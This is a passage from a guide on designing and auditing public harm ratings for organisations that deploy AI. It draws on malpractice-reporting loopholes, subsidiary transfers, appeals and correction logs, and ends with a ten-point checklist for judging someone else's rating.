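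A regulator could also keep ratings private and use them only to plan inspections. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on later research, concludes that report cards affect both patient selection and quality only when the public can see them. Private ratings may therefore give deployers less reason to avoid difficult work, but also less reason to improve.

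### Settlements that leave out the doctor's name

Insurers and others that pay malpractice claims on a doctor's behalf must report the payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank, where hospitals and licensing boards look up doctors. Public Citizen's *'Corporate Shield' Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014) describes how the parties can avoid such a report. During settlement talks, the patient agrees to drop the doctor from the case, which leaves the hospital as the defendant. The hospital then pays, and the payment does not appear on the doctor's record.

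The official rule covers the most obvious version of this. NPDB (2025) says that a payment made on condition that the doctor is dropped from the lawsuit must be reported as a payment for the doctor, but a payment made solely for the benefit of a hospital need not be. HeplerBroom's *Medical Malpractice Payments for Individual Practitioners*, a law firm's guide, explains that a payment may not have to be reported if the patient dropped the doctor before the settlement, dropping the doctor was not a condition of the settlement, and the release does not name the doctor. The government proposed a stricter rule in 1998 and withdrew it in 2009. In 2016, after Public Citizen sued to get an answer to its petition, the health department refused to close the loophole.

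Nobody knows how many payments go unreported in this way. Alliance for Patient Safety quotes a 2003 report in which the health department said the extent "cannot be measured with available data". Public Citizen thinks the practice helps explain why reported payments fell over the previous decade, since more doctors had become hospital employees. If so, some of the apparent improvement in care came from a change in who employed doctors.

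A company that deploys AI can settle confidentially too, often before anyone files a lawsuit. If a complaint is already public, the incident should stay in the database as alleged, with a note that the parties settled on undisclosed terms. To count settlements that never became public, the builder can ask each rated deployer for its usage figures and the number of AI-related claims it has settled.

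A deployer can shed a bad record by moving its AI to another company. Suppose it has 40 incidents in 10 million uses. If the industry average is 2 per million and is given the weight of 1 million uses, the deployer's shrunken rate is (40 + 2) ÷ (10 + 1), or 3.8 per million. If it moves the system to a new subsidiary that the database treats as unrelated, the subsidiary starts at the average of 2 per million. The incident history should therefore follow both the system and the company that controls it.

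The data bank's rule for a practice owned by one doctor is a useful precedent. Under NPDB's *Medical Malpractice Payments and Sole Shareholder Employees*, paying through the doctor's company doesn't by itself remove the duty to report. When a contractor runs the AI, coders can record both the contractor and the organisation that hired it. If a hospital outsources its triage calls, coders should count the incidents against both organisations and the calls as uses for both. Otherwise the hospital could improve its rating by outsourcing its most dangerous work.

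### Publishing and correcting

The builder should publish the codebook, the formula and the agreement figures for each field. This makes the ratings easier to game, but secrecy doesn't prevent gaming. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how much a given fix will raise a company's security score without revealing the scoring formula. This is harmless if the fixes also prevent breaches, but a company could use the predictions to choose fixes that only raise its score. The builder should therefore repeat the predictive test every year, because a rating that predicted harm before publication may no longer do so once deployers adapt to it.

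The builder should base the minimum data for a rating on a deployer's expected incidents, not its recorded ones. If the builder rated only deployers with at least four recorded incidents, a large deployer with none would never get credit for that. Four expected incidents is a sensible minimum because, with fewer than about 3.7, even a deployer with no recorded incidents would be within the range where 95% of average deployers fall by chance.

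Rated companies need a way to challenge mistakes. Bitsight's *What Is the Benefit To an Outside-In Approach to Security Ratings?* says that rated companies may challenge the data behind their scores. GAO's audit of the data bank found that duplicate reports made some doctors' records look longer than they were, and that coding errors could mislead hospitals about how severe a disciplinary action had been. Under the bank's guidebook, NPDB (2001), doctors first take a dispute to the organisation that filed the report. If that fails, they can ask for a federal review after 30 days. The bank then sends any corrected report to everyone who received the old one. The *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023) argues that this review is too limited for reports that can end a career. For an AI rating, someone who did not code the incident should decide the appeal and review the coding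 as well as the facts.

Appeals can bias the ratings because companies only challenge errors that hurt them. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents, and coders wrongly add 10 to each company's count and miss another 10. Both counts are still 100 because the errors cancel out. If one company gets its 10 false entries removed, its count falls to 90 and it looks 10% safer than the company that didn't appeal. Whenever an appeal succeeds, coders should check for the same error at other companies and look for missed incidents at the company that appealed.

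For each correction, a public log should show the old and new values, the date, the reason, who asked for it and whether it changed a band. Every edition of the rating needs a date and a version number, and old editions should remain available so that a supplier that lost a contract can later see which rating the buyer used. When the method changes, the builder should recalculate earlier editions with the new method and publish the results beside the originals.

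Deployers should also get credit for disclosing incidents, because under a plain count those that report honestly look worse. The credit should appear beside the harm rate, for example as the number of incidents the deployer was first to disclose and how long it took to disclose them. If the credit were included in the rate, a dangerous company could offset harm by disclosing it promptly.

### A checklist for someone else's rating

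A rating without usage figures or a public codebook fails at once, whatever its other merits. For the rest, a buyer or regulator can ask:

1. Do the usage figures cover the same systems, tasks and period as the incidents?
2. Do coders agree well on who deployed the system and whether harm occurred, with separate figures for each field?
3. Did a person check the deployer's name in every record that counts?
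4. How much more completely would one deployer's incidents have to reach the database to reverse the result, and is that plausible?
5. Does the publisher show the uncertainty, and leave deployers with too little data unrated?
6. Did the rating predict later incidents better than size and sector did?
7. Did it also predict harm that audits, inspections or insurers found independently?
8. Would a deployer's rating stay the same if it moved its AI to a subsidiary, settled a claim quietly or stopped disclosing its own failures?
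9. Can a rated company appeal to someone independent, and can outsiders see the corrections and old editions?
10. Does any rated company pay for the rating or supply the model that codes the incidents?
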